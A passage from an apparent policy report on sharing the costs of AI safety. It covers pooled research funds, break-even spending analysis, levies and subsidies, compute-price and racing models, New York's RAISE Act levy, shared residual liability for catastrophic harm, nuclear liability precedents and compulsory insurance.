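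Pooling can also be slow. ITER, an international fusion project that includes rival powers, shares enormous costs between its members, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups are on course to overtake it. Sometimes a leader does better by giving a safety measure away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much else.

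### How much a larger programme would have to achieve

A much larger pool would probably need taxpayers' money. One way to judge whether it would be worth the cost is a break-even analysis, which calculates the minimum benefit needed to cover that cost. This is easier than predicting the actual benefit, which nobody can do reliably for safety research.

In 2026 researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this method to a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to the abstract reproduced in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), they asked whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

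If AI accidents would otherwise cost a country $100 billion a year for ten years, a $10 billion safety programme breaks even by preventing 1 percent of the damage. For a catastrophe, the break-even point depends on the value placed on the lives at stake. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of $10 million per life, which implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. At that value, a $10 billion programme protecting 340 million Americans breaks even if it lowers the chance of them all dying by about 3 in a million.

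Jones's estimates are much higher. The $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person, so if the danger would arrive over the next twenty years, spending up to 5 percent of GDP annually could make sense, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the model's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent a year is justified even with no weight given to future generations. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, thousands of times the size of the two existing funds.

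The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that the money would reduce risk enough. Poor research could fail to achieve even a reduction of 3 in a million, and research that speeds up capabilities could raise the risk. It is also unclear how quickly the field could use $10 billion. Funding all 800 applications to the Alignment Project at the average grant size would have cost about $480 million, and the reviewers thought most were not worth shortlisting. A bigger programme would have to train new researchers or buy expensive resources such as compute.

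A programme can be well worth its cost to the public and still fail the participation condition for every lab that might fund it. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so if it spent $10 billion alone, the spending would pay off only if it cut the chance of ruin by at least 2 percentage points. The national threshold of 3 in a million is thousands of times lower.

### Does the pool add to what labs would have done?

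A lab that gives $5 million to a fund and cuts $5 million from its own safety team has moved its safety spending without increasing it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant increases the number of vetted projects the Alignment Project can fund, and that the company also invests heavily in its own alignment research. Determining whether OpenAI's total safety spending rose would require figures for its in-house spending before and after the grant.

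A better reason to expect new research is that outside researchers do different work from labs. OpenAI says labs are well placed to do studies that need frontier models and a lot of compute, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. The Alignment Project supports work in areas such as complexity theory, cryptography and cognitive science, much of which a lab's own team would probably never have started.

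Evidence from medicine also suggests that outside funding need not replace private money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes the shortage of AI assurance (work that checks whether systems are safe) as a market failure. It argues that the US National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because drug companies can build on public research and sell the resulting medicines, whereas an AI lab often has nothing to sell after a safety project.

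Private demand for safety may be higher than this implies. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) argues that firms and countries that manage AI accidents well could overtake those that adopt the technology first. Suppose one firm gains 100 a year from AI but loses 30 to accidents, while a second starts two years later with the same gains but loses only 10. The second firm catches up nine years after the first one started. If Jackson is right, companies have a reason to pay for safety themselves, but also to keep what they learn out of the pool.

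### Who sets the agenda?

OpenAI says its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The timing partly supports this, since applications had closed months before the company joined. However, the Project's rules let each funder score proposals by its own criteria, so a funder could favour certain projects without changing the process.

The AI Safety Fund is less independent of its funders than it used to be. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered it independently at first, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The developers' industry body therefore manages grants for research that may find fault with their products. This doesn't prove that anyone has biased a grant decision, but a new independent administrator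 would make the fund easier to trust.

Advisers can have interests as well. Bengio is one of the expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus, and LawZero received a grant. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment.

Choosing the research questions probably matters more than choosing between applicants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The Project accepts policy studies if they fit its priorities. A study of whether companies should stop building more powerful systems would fit them less well, and companies that build such systems have little reason to ask for one.

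### Does cheaper safety knowledge slow anyone down?

When the Alignment Project launched, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that alignment progress was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development" (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). A research fund can narrow that gap by speeding up safety work, but it could also speed up or slow down AI development itself.

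In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, faster progress in safety makes joint pacing easier to sustain, because waiting is more attractive when it soon makes the next step less dangerous. But a lab that is holding back a model because it lacks a safeguard may release it as soon as a pool publishes one. This is a good outcome if the safeguard works, but if it only appears to work, the pool has removed a useful delay. A lab may also spend the money it saves through the pool on more chips.

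Pooling research, like splitting bills, does not cover positional costs. A lab may still reject a safeguard that would drive away customers, even if the research behind it was free.

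## Taxes and subsidies that change the price of safety

A government can make labs more willing to adopt costly safeguards by charging them for risky behaviour, paying them for careful behaviour, or both. If a levy (a compulsory charge) funds the subsidy, careless developers cover part of careful developers' safety costs. The term "safety tax" refers to the added cost of making AI safe, not to a levy that anyone collects.

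### Charging careless labs to pay careful ones

In the two-lab example, the safety measure cost a lab 6, and each adoption was worth 4 to each lab. Suppose a regulator charges a lab 3 for not adopting the measure and gives the money to the other lab if it has adopted. If neither adopts, both get their money back. When only A adopts, A gets −2 + 3 = 1 and B gets 4 − 3 = 1. When both adopt, they get 2 each and no money changes hands. These are the same results as when the labs split every bill, so both adopt. Any charge above 2 would also lead both to adopt.

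The regulator only needs to know whether a lab has adopted the measure, so a lab gains nothing by submitting a false invoice, and the law can compel B to pay. The levy can also cover a positional cost, because its size doesn't depend on the bill. Suppose a lab that holds off takes business worth 5 from a rival that adopts. If A adopts, B gets 9 by holding off and only 2 by adopting too, so B will adopt only if holding off costs it more than 7. Splitting A's bill would cost B just 3, but the levy can be set above 7. However, the regulator would have to estimate the lost business, and it could not easily collect the levy from a rival in another country.

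A subsidy without a levy would also have to exceed 2 per lab, and taxpayers would have to fund it. The levy costs taxpayers nothing in this example, but it is a poor source of revenue because labs stop paying it once they become careful. A government that needs steady income for a testing agency would do better to tax something labs will keep doing, such as selling AI services.

With more labs and different degrees of caution, a regulator could use a feebate, which combines a fee with a rebate:

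payment = rate × (lab's own risk score − average risk score)

If three labs have risk scores of 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5. A feebate of $10 million per point above or below the average would charge the riskiest lab $40 million and pay the other two $30 million and $10 million. The payments always balance, but each lab's score also affects the average, so a lab that lowers its own score by one point gains only about $6.7 million. It also loses about $3.3 million for each point by which it helps a rival improve, which would discourage labs from sharing safety findings. A fixed benchmark would remove that penalty, but then the fees might not cover the rebates.

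### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Experts may disagree about a lab's risk score, whereas a government can change the price of compute with a tax on chips or a discount on cloud services. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined how such price changes affect safety. In their model, labs compete for a prize worth 1. Each buys compute at a price of r per unit and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ):

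- performance: p = B × Xₚ^β
- safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, while β and α measure how quickly the results grow with compute. If β is 0.5, a lab needs four times the compute to double its performance. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 0, capability has no effect on safety, but if θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the lab spends more on safety work.

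A lab's chance of winning, q, is its own performance divided by the total performance of all the labs. Its safety level s gives the odds that it will avoid causing a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of s / (1 + s) = 90 percent. In the main version of the model any lab can cause a disaster, and the chance of a safe outcome, σ, is the product of the labs' separate probabilities. Two labs at 90 percent give a σ of 81 percent. In another version, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If a disaster costs a lab d, its expected payoff in the main version is

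σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xₚ + Xₛ).

Each lab therefore weighs a better chance of winning against a higher chance that nobody collects the prize. It ignores the harm a disaster does to its rivals.

When the labs are identical, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety shows why. If a lab multiplies all its compute by c and keeps the same split, its safety level changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. The table shows what happens when two labs that start at s = 9 each quadruple their compute.

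| θ | Each lab's safety level | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 → 12.7 | 81% → 86% |
| 1 | 9 → 9 | 81% → 81% |
| 2 | 9 → 4.5 | 81% → 67% |

At θ = 2, the extra compute adds more danger than safety, so a compute tax that reverses the increase would help. At θ = 0.5, the same tax would do harm because labs would cut back on safety work that had been keeping pace. Cheaper chips act like a subsidy to every lab, so if θ is above the threshold, the race becomes more dangerous as hardware improves, even if no government changes its policy.

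The calculation in the table is exact, but it assumes that labs never change their split. Jensen and colleagues also let the split change, solved the model on a computer for many combinations of parameters, and found the same threshold. They describe their claims as robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results. It is also unclear which side of the threshold real AI development is on, so a government that taxed compute to improve safety would be guessing at θ. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that some measures of safety improve steadily with compute, but note that there is far less research on this than on performance.

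Making only safety compute cheaper would avoid the guess, but a lab can use a discounted chip for either purpose. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a lab gets cheap compute if it commits to a certain level of safety. Somebody would have to check that the lab kept its commitment.

### Whom to subsidise

A government could instead make compute cheaper for one lab. In an example where one lab always pays a price of 1, Jensen and colleagues gradually lowered the other lab's price. Unless θ was low, the chance of a safe outcome fell at first, but it rose towards 100 percent as the price approached zero.

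With a modest discount on compute, the favoured lab buys more and puts some of it into performance, which makes its system harder to secure. Its rival still has a good chance of winning and may cut corners to keep up. With a huge discount, the rival can barely compete, so the favoured lab no longer needs to worry about being overtaken and can put its cheap compute into safety.

This result depends on the prize being fixed. A lab that valued more powerful AI for its own sake would have a reason to keep improving performance even without a rival. The policy also amounts to choosing a near-monopolist, which the other labs would not accept voluntarily. And if the government ran out of money halfway, the race could be more dangerous than before.

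For more realistic subsidies, the best recipient depends on how the labs differ. Jensen and colleagues compared two labs, one twice as productive at performance research, and halved the compute price for one or both. When θ was moderately high, subsidizing the leader was best, because subsidizing the laggard would have narrowed the gap and given both labs more reason to cut corners. When θ was very high, subsidizing neither lab was best. When θ was low, both labs were willing to invest in safety, but a bigger lead would have pushed the laggard to neglect it, so the laggard was often the better recipient. This fits the earlier point that basic safeguards need to reach the weakest developer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the laggard's safety matters less, and the leader is the better recipient for any θ above −1, including some cases where more capable systems are easier to make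 safe.

Subsidising the more cautious lab can reduce safety. Suppose one lab correctly believes that safety is hard to achieve and the other thinks it is easy. If the second lab is wildly overconfident and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the first lab. If the two labs' beliefs are closer, or if any lab can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious lab may reduce safety.

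A lab might also be cautious because it expects to lose more in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found that, in that case, subsidising the less cautious lab was often better. The less cautious lab cuts safety when its rival is subsidised, while the more cautious lab changes its level of safety less. In practice, this policy would create a perverse incentive, since labs could earn a subsidy by looking reckless. The model avoids this problem because it assumes the government already knows what each lab believes.

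### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

Labs in that model make a single decision. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, two developers each play safe or unsafe, and they split a benefit b in proportion to their speeds. Playing safe costs c, and an unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one. The matrix gives the row player's payoff in one round and its value when b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

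| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Play unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

The developer that finishes first also wins a prize, which the two share if they tie. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 for a race of about 100 rounds, so it is far larger than any payoff in the matrix. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, but it risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings.

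If risk is 60 percent, two safe developers each average 51 per round over the race, and two unsafe ones each average about 31. An unsafe developer that faces a safe one averages about 61, while its rival averages 0.6. Each developer does better by playing unsafe whatever the other does, although both would do better if both played safe than if both played unsafe. Playing safe at first and then copying the rival's last move doesn't solve the problem, because the prize matters so much more than the payoff from any one round. This is less encouraging than Askell and her co-authors' view that repeated dealings should help.

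Han and colleagues modelled a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), safe behaviour spreads without intervention when the disaster risk is above 78 percent (1 − 1/(3s)). Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers behaved safely. Below 33 percent (1 − 1/s), developers do better as a group when they all behave unsafely.

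To change these outcomes, some safe developers slow down rivals that play unsafe, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. This also slows the punisher. Even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target, a strong enough sanction makes safe development prevail throughout the middle range. Sanctions that slow the punisher a little and the target a lot also greatly reduce unsafe behaviour there. But these sanctions also suppress unsafe development below 33 percent, which leaves the developers worse off, a result Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

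Rewards avoid that danger. A safe developer can give up some speed to help another safe developer move faster, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Suppose it gives up 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3. By the paper's formula, developers who reward each other can then outcompete unsafe ones when the disaster risk is above 44 percent, instead of 78 percent. But a safe developer does even better by accepting rewards and never giving any, so rewarders stay rare. Funding the rewards through a government levy would remove this free-rider problem.

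Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, while sanctions may work better when the danger is clearly high. But they judge outcomes only by the developers' payoffs. In their model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's winnings but doesn't harm the public. If outsiders could be hurt, some regulation that looks excessive would be sensible protection. Rewards also speed up safe developers, which doesn't help if AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up.

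Han and colleagues derived the thresholds of 33, 44 and 78 percent algebraically, assuming a very large prize. They compared cheap and costly sanctions numerically, for a population of 100 developers with the payoffs given above. They chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data on AI companies. In their model, developers impose sanctions on each other. They did not model a state levy, which might have a similar effect by leaving unsafe labs with less money for compute.

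### Safety costs for companies that buy AI

Many companies buy access to another firm's model and use it in their own products. If the model misbehaves, the buyer may lose customers or pay a fine. Tsoy gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbot might offer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much safety data to train on, and each agency bargains with it over an access fee. The agencies then add safety data of their own and compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

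a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the cost of imperfect safety. The amount of the agency's own data is k, and the amount of the provider's is n. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows, and ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it is less relevant to the agency's work. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's data points are worth 100 of the agency's own.

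Each agency aims for a certain total amount of data. If that total is 300 and the provider supplies the equivalent of 100, the agency adds 200. If the provider doubles its contribution to 200, the agency cuts its own to 100 and its chatbot is no safer. Extra spending by the provider makes the product safer only after the agencies have stopped adding data. A government that wants safer products should therefore subsidise the agencies while they are still investing, and the provider once they have stopped.

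A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from rivals, so competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits. But fierce competition shrinks each agency's profits, which can reduce what it spends on safety.

The provider benefits from safety because agencies will pay a higher access fee for a safer model. Suppose an improvement costs the provider 10 and is worth 3 to each of five agencies, or 15 in total. If bargaining gives the provider half of that value, it earns 7.5, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't make the improvement. A tax of 0.6 on each agency would raise 3 for the provider, leaving it 0.5 ahead and each agency 0.9 ahead. Tsoy suggests this kind of subsidy, with taxes on the participants covering part of the cost. The provider invests more in safety when agencies pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each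 token, the small chunks of text that a model processes.

Tsoy compares several options for a regulator:

| Option | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for finished products | Rises if the standard exceeds what firms would choose | Firms may stop using the model |
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Rises if firms don't fully offset the extra investment | The provider may leave the market |
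| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, so slower adoption |
| Subsidy to firms | Rises if they are still investing | Needs public money |
| Subsidy to the provider | Rises if firms have stopped investing | Needs public money or a tax on participants |

Neither standard reduces total safety investment in Tsoy's model, whereas in Gan's model of the AI race, labs can respond to compulsory safety spending by racing faster. Tsoy's main results are theorems, but they apply to a simplified market in which the firms are alike, AI doesn't drive any of them out of business, and the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. The model also excludes catastrophic risks, and its measure of market welfare doesn't directly count harm to consumers from accidents. It is therefore more useful for understanding embarrassing chatbot errors than for understanding labs that might endanger millions of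 people.

### Levies that pay for oversight

Politicians have suggested many taxes on AI, mostly for purposes other than safety. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists charges on data centres, chips, data, revenue and tokens, among others. The aims in its executive summary include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, but not AI safety. A chip tax would still raise the price of compute, which could increase or reduce safety depending on θ.

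Proposals in Congress include a tax on tokens and another on the energy that data centres use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). One token tax would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger levy. AI companies with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million would give half of their stock to a public fund, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The proceeds would go to dividends for the public, housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). A new commission would vote the government's shares and appoint company directors, who could press for more caution. But the 50 percent rate would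 not depend on how careful a company is.

New York has enacted a levy that pays for oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pay "pro rata shares" of the state's cost of administering the law. The charge applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It covers models developed, deployed or operated in New York, so a company can't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

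The act sets neither a rate nor a formula for the shares. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the law, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. If eight companies split this equally, each would pay $1.3 million. "Pro rata" could also mean in proportion to revenue or another measure of size. The state's Department of Financial Services, which contains the new AI office, already charges cryptocurrency firms for their supervision. As Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* explains, those firms split the baseline cost equally, and larger and more complex ones pay extra for the additional supervision they need. A similar rule for AI would charge more to the companies that take up most of the regulators' time.

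A developer that doesn't pay may not operate a frontier model in New York, and the office can impose a penalty equal to the amount the developer owes. This makes free-riding difficult within the state, but other states and countries can still read the published safety frameworks without contributing. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that the state was hiring staff for the office, and New York has since launched its registration portal, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

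The levy should give the office a steadier income than a charge that disappears when labs behave well. But it does little to change the price of safety, because the act does not reduce a company's share when it improves its safeguards, and a few million dollars is trivial to a company with billions in revenue. A broader levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than twice the combined size of the two pooled research funds. Halving the rate for labs that pass independent safety tests would also give labs a reason to improve their safeguards.

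Congress has considered a different division of costs. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months. Each developer would therefore arrange its own audits instead of paying into a common fund. The draft's sponsors later split it into several bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would replace New York's frontier safety law with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress passes it, New York could lose its levy soon after the first invoices go out.

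## Shared liability for catastrophic harm

New York's levy applies whether or not a developer's models ever hurt anyone. Under liability law, a developer pays only after causing harm, but the prospect of paying can make it more careful. That incentive works only if the developer has enough money to pay.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $0.5 billion, so the firm is better off without it. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof. If the disaster happens, victims or taxpayers bear the remaining $900 billion.

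Losses on this scale have precedents. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The labs' insurance is far smaller. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a report by the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

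Evidence from other industries suggests that firms respond to this limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of judgment-proof behaviour, and evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce it. The prospect of bankruptcy also gives firms a small reason to spend more on safety, however, because they would lose that money anyway if a disaster bankrupted them. At a 1 percent risk of such a disaster, this lowers the effective cost of safety by only 1 percent.

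### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that when a frontier AI firm causes a catastrophe and cannot pay its full liability, the other frontier AI firms should pay the rest. The responsible firm would normally pay all it could, and its competitors would divide the remainder according to how risky each of them is. The proposal follows the model of US states' insurance guaranty associations, which collect money from the surviving insurers when one becomes insolvent.

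Suppose the careless firm has four rivals, each also worth $100 billion but posing no risk of its own. If the disaster happens, all five firms lose everything and the victims receive $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The table shows the expected losses.

| Who bears the loss | Without sharing | With shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| Careless firm | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Each of the four rivals | $0 | $1 billion |
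| Victims or taxpayers | $9 billion | $5 billion |

The careless firm's exposure has not risen, so it has no new reason to be careful. But each rival now faces an expected loss of $1 billion from another firm's carelessness. Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that this shared exposure would lead firms to monitor each other and cooperate on safety.

The $2 billion safeguard shows how that might happen. Under shared liability, halving the risk saves each of the five firms $0.5 billion, or $2.5 billion in total. If they split the safeguard's cost equally, each pays $0.4 billion and comes out $0.1 billion ahead. However, each firm would do better still if the others paid, so the free-rider problem returns in a smaller group.

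Friedman also expects firms to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share alignment tools, and perhaps set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Friedman would exempt such agreements from antitrust law to remove any doubt that they are legal. A careless firm might still refuse to show competitors how its models work. Firms also have a commercial reason to call faster competitors dangerous, so independent auditors would probably have to judge such complaints.

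Shared liability could affect the race between AI labs more directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may hold back because a disaster would end both firms' profits. In reality, a disaster at one lab might leave its rivals in business, or even help them. Making the rivals pay for part of the harm would bring their situation closer to the one in the model. But a lab outside the jurisdiction would owe nothing and could gain ground while the others paid.

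A careful firm expects to lose $1 billion by joining this scheme and nothing by staying out, so a law would have to compel it to join. Friedman proposes basing each firm's share on its riskiness, much as the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges riskier banks more.

Risk-based shares make a difference in a smaller disaster. If the harm is $300 billion, the careless firm pays $100 billion and its four rivals pay the other $200 billion. With risk scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the rivals pay $25 billion, $25 billion, $50 billion and $100 billion. If the riskiest rival lowers its score from 4 to 2, its share falls to about $67 billion. In the $1 trillion disaster, the scores make no difference because every rival loses everything.

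Friedman suggests calculating the score with a formula that includes compute, the number of parameters in a firm's models and its revenue from AI. Like a safety fund that charges by size, this formula would reward a firm for being small rather than for having good safeguards, so the score should also include the results of independent safety tests.

The standard objection to spreading losses is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Friedman's simplest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible firm has paid all it can, so that firm is no better protected than it is today. The threshold only shifts the risk of the remaining losses from the public to competitors, who may be better able to reduce it.

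Friedman is not sure that exhausting the responsible firm's assets before rivals pay is always wise. A bankrupt firm might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. Rivals could instead start paying once damages exceed a fixed sum, with the responsible firm treating their payments as a loan. This would keep the firm in business but bring back some moral hazard. Whatever the threshold, the scheme applies only if courts find the responsible firm liable.

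### How American nuclear operators share liability

The United States already has a form of shared liability for nuclear accidents. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners responsible for damage to the public, limits how much they can owe, and spreads large losses across the industry. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
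|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal amounts per reactor | About $15.0 billion, or $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners | About $0.8 billion, or $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

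Owners pay ordinary premiums for the first layer, averaging about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that writes these policies, treats the $500 million as a lifetime total for the site, so earlier claims can reduce the remaining coverage.

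Retrospective premiums become due only after an accident whose damages exceed the first layer. Federal regulations (eCFR) limit them to about $24.7 million per reactor per year. At that rate, an owner would take more than six years to pay the full $158 million. The limit makes it less likely that one accident will bankrupt the industry, but victims may have to wait for their money.

The regulations also require each owner to prove every year that it could pay its share, for example with a letter of credit or government securities held in escrow. If an owner still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, place a claim on its property, and suspend or revoke its licence. An AI scheme would need similar powers, since a lab that has spent its cash on chips might have a high valuation but little money available to pay victims.

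For the top layer, the act provides a procedure for Congress to consider further compensation but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, does not specify where the money would come from. This is a weaker commitment than insurance, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), like many other accounts, describes the government as the layer's insurer.

Critics call the limit a subsidy because owners don't pay for the worst accidents. Damages to the public from the Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the system gives victims a secure source of compensation and may pay them sooner than ordinary lawsuits would. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979,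 insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

No accident has reached the second layer, so there is little evidence on whether retrospective premiums make owners monitor each other. The financial incentive looks modest. Even if a major accident had a 1 percent chance of happening somewhere each year, an owner would expect to pay less than $1.7 million a year per reactor. Owners also owe the same amount per reactor regardless of how safely they operate.

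Nuclear power also has far more participants than frontier AI. Five labs would have to promise $3 billion each to provide a $15 billion layer. A commitment that large would probably give each lab a stronger reason to watch its rivals than a reactor owner has, but a young company would find it much harder to afford.

### Compulsory insurance against catastrophe

Trout would put more weight on insurers than on rivals. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure itself against losses that would fall on other people, so the government would have to make insurance compulsory. The firm would then pay for some of the risk every year through its premiums, instead of only after a disaster. Insurance creates moral hazard too, but an insurer can counter it by inspecting the firm, charging more for bad practices or refusing cover. Trout calls it a net regulatory effect when these efforts prevent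 more harm than the insurance encourages.

The design of the requirement matters a great deal, and Trout contrasts two versions:

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many AI developers and users | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, with many exclusions | Named catastrophic risks that insurers may not exclude |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
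| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the firm's own subsidiary | An independent insurer with a high financial rating |

The rule about subsidiaries targets pure captives, which insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives, but smaller labs could not easily set them up. A captive moves money within a company without involving an outsider who could object to the risks.

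Trout expects ordinary insurers to be unwilling to provide much more than $500 million of cover. Trout's preferred solution is a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the firms it insures. If the labs failed to set one up, the government could make insurance companies provide cover through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more. The nuclear industry uses both. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting association, covers harm to the public, and a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers damage at the plants.

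Even the strong requirement would cover only a small part of a catastrophe. If the $1 trillion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected payout on a $2 billion policy is $20 million a year. An insurer that charges 10 percent of the limit would set the premium at $200 million. Both amounts are far below the $10 billion of expected annual harm, so a discount for better safeguards would not persuade the firm to spend $2 billion on them. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more, because a lab without cover could not legally operate.

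That power depends on the insurer's independence. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a mutual is independent enough because no single member controls its board. But five labs that all want to move faster could still agree on lenient rules. Government-appointed directors, or outside insurers with their own money at stake, would make this harder.

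Trout also wants labs to be liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers every lab might therefore discourage research that raises the industry's standard, because a higher standard would make its other clients easier to sue. Insurers may also spend money on lawyers instead of safety. With no-fault liability, the main way to reduce claims is to reduce harm. Trout points to workplace injuries, which fell by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945, after American states made employers clearly liable for them. Factories also changed in many other ways over that period.

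Courts could also address the judgment-proof problem by making firms pay for near misses, while they still have money. Trout and colleagues mention a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to use punitive damages for this purpose. Suppose a model causes $100 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion. A court could add $10 billion for the catastrophe that might have happened, and a $100 billion firm could pay it. However, the court would have to estimate the probability of something that did not occur, and the parties may find it hard to agree on a figure. A lab might also hide its near misses.

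### Can insurers price AI safety?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars of cyber insurance, doubt that insurers would set prices that encourage AI firms to become safer. According to CSIS's summary of their evidence, cyber insurers competed on price and coverage, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Insurers built a successful business while doing little to regulate their customers.

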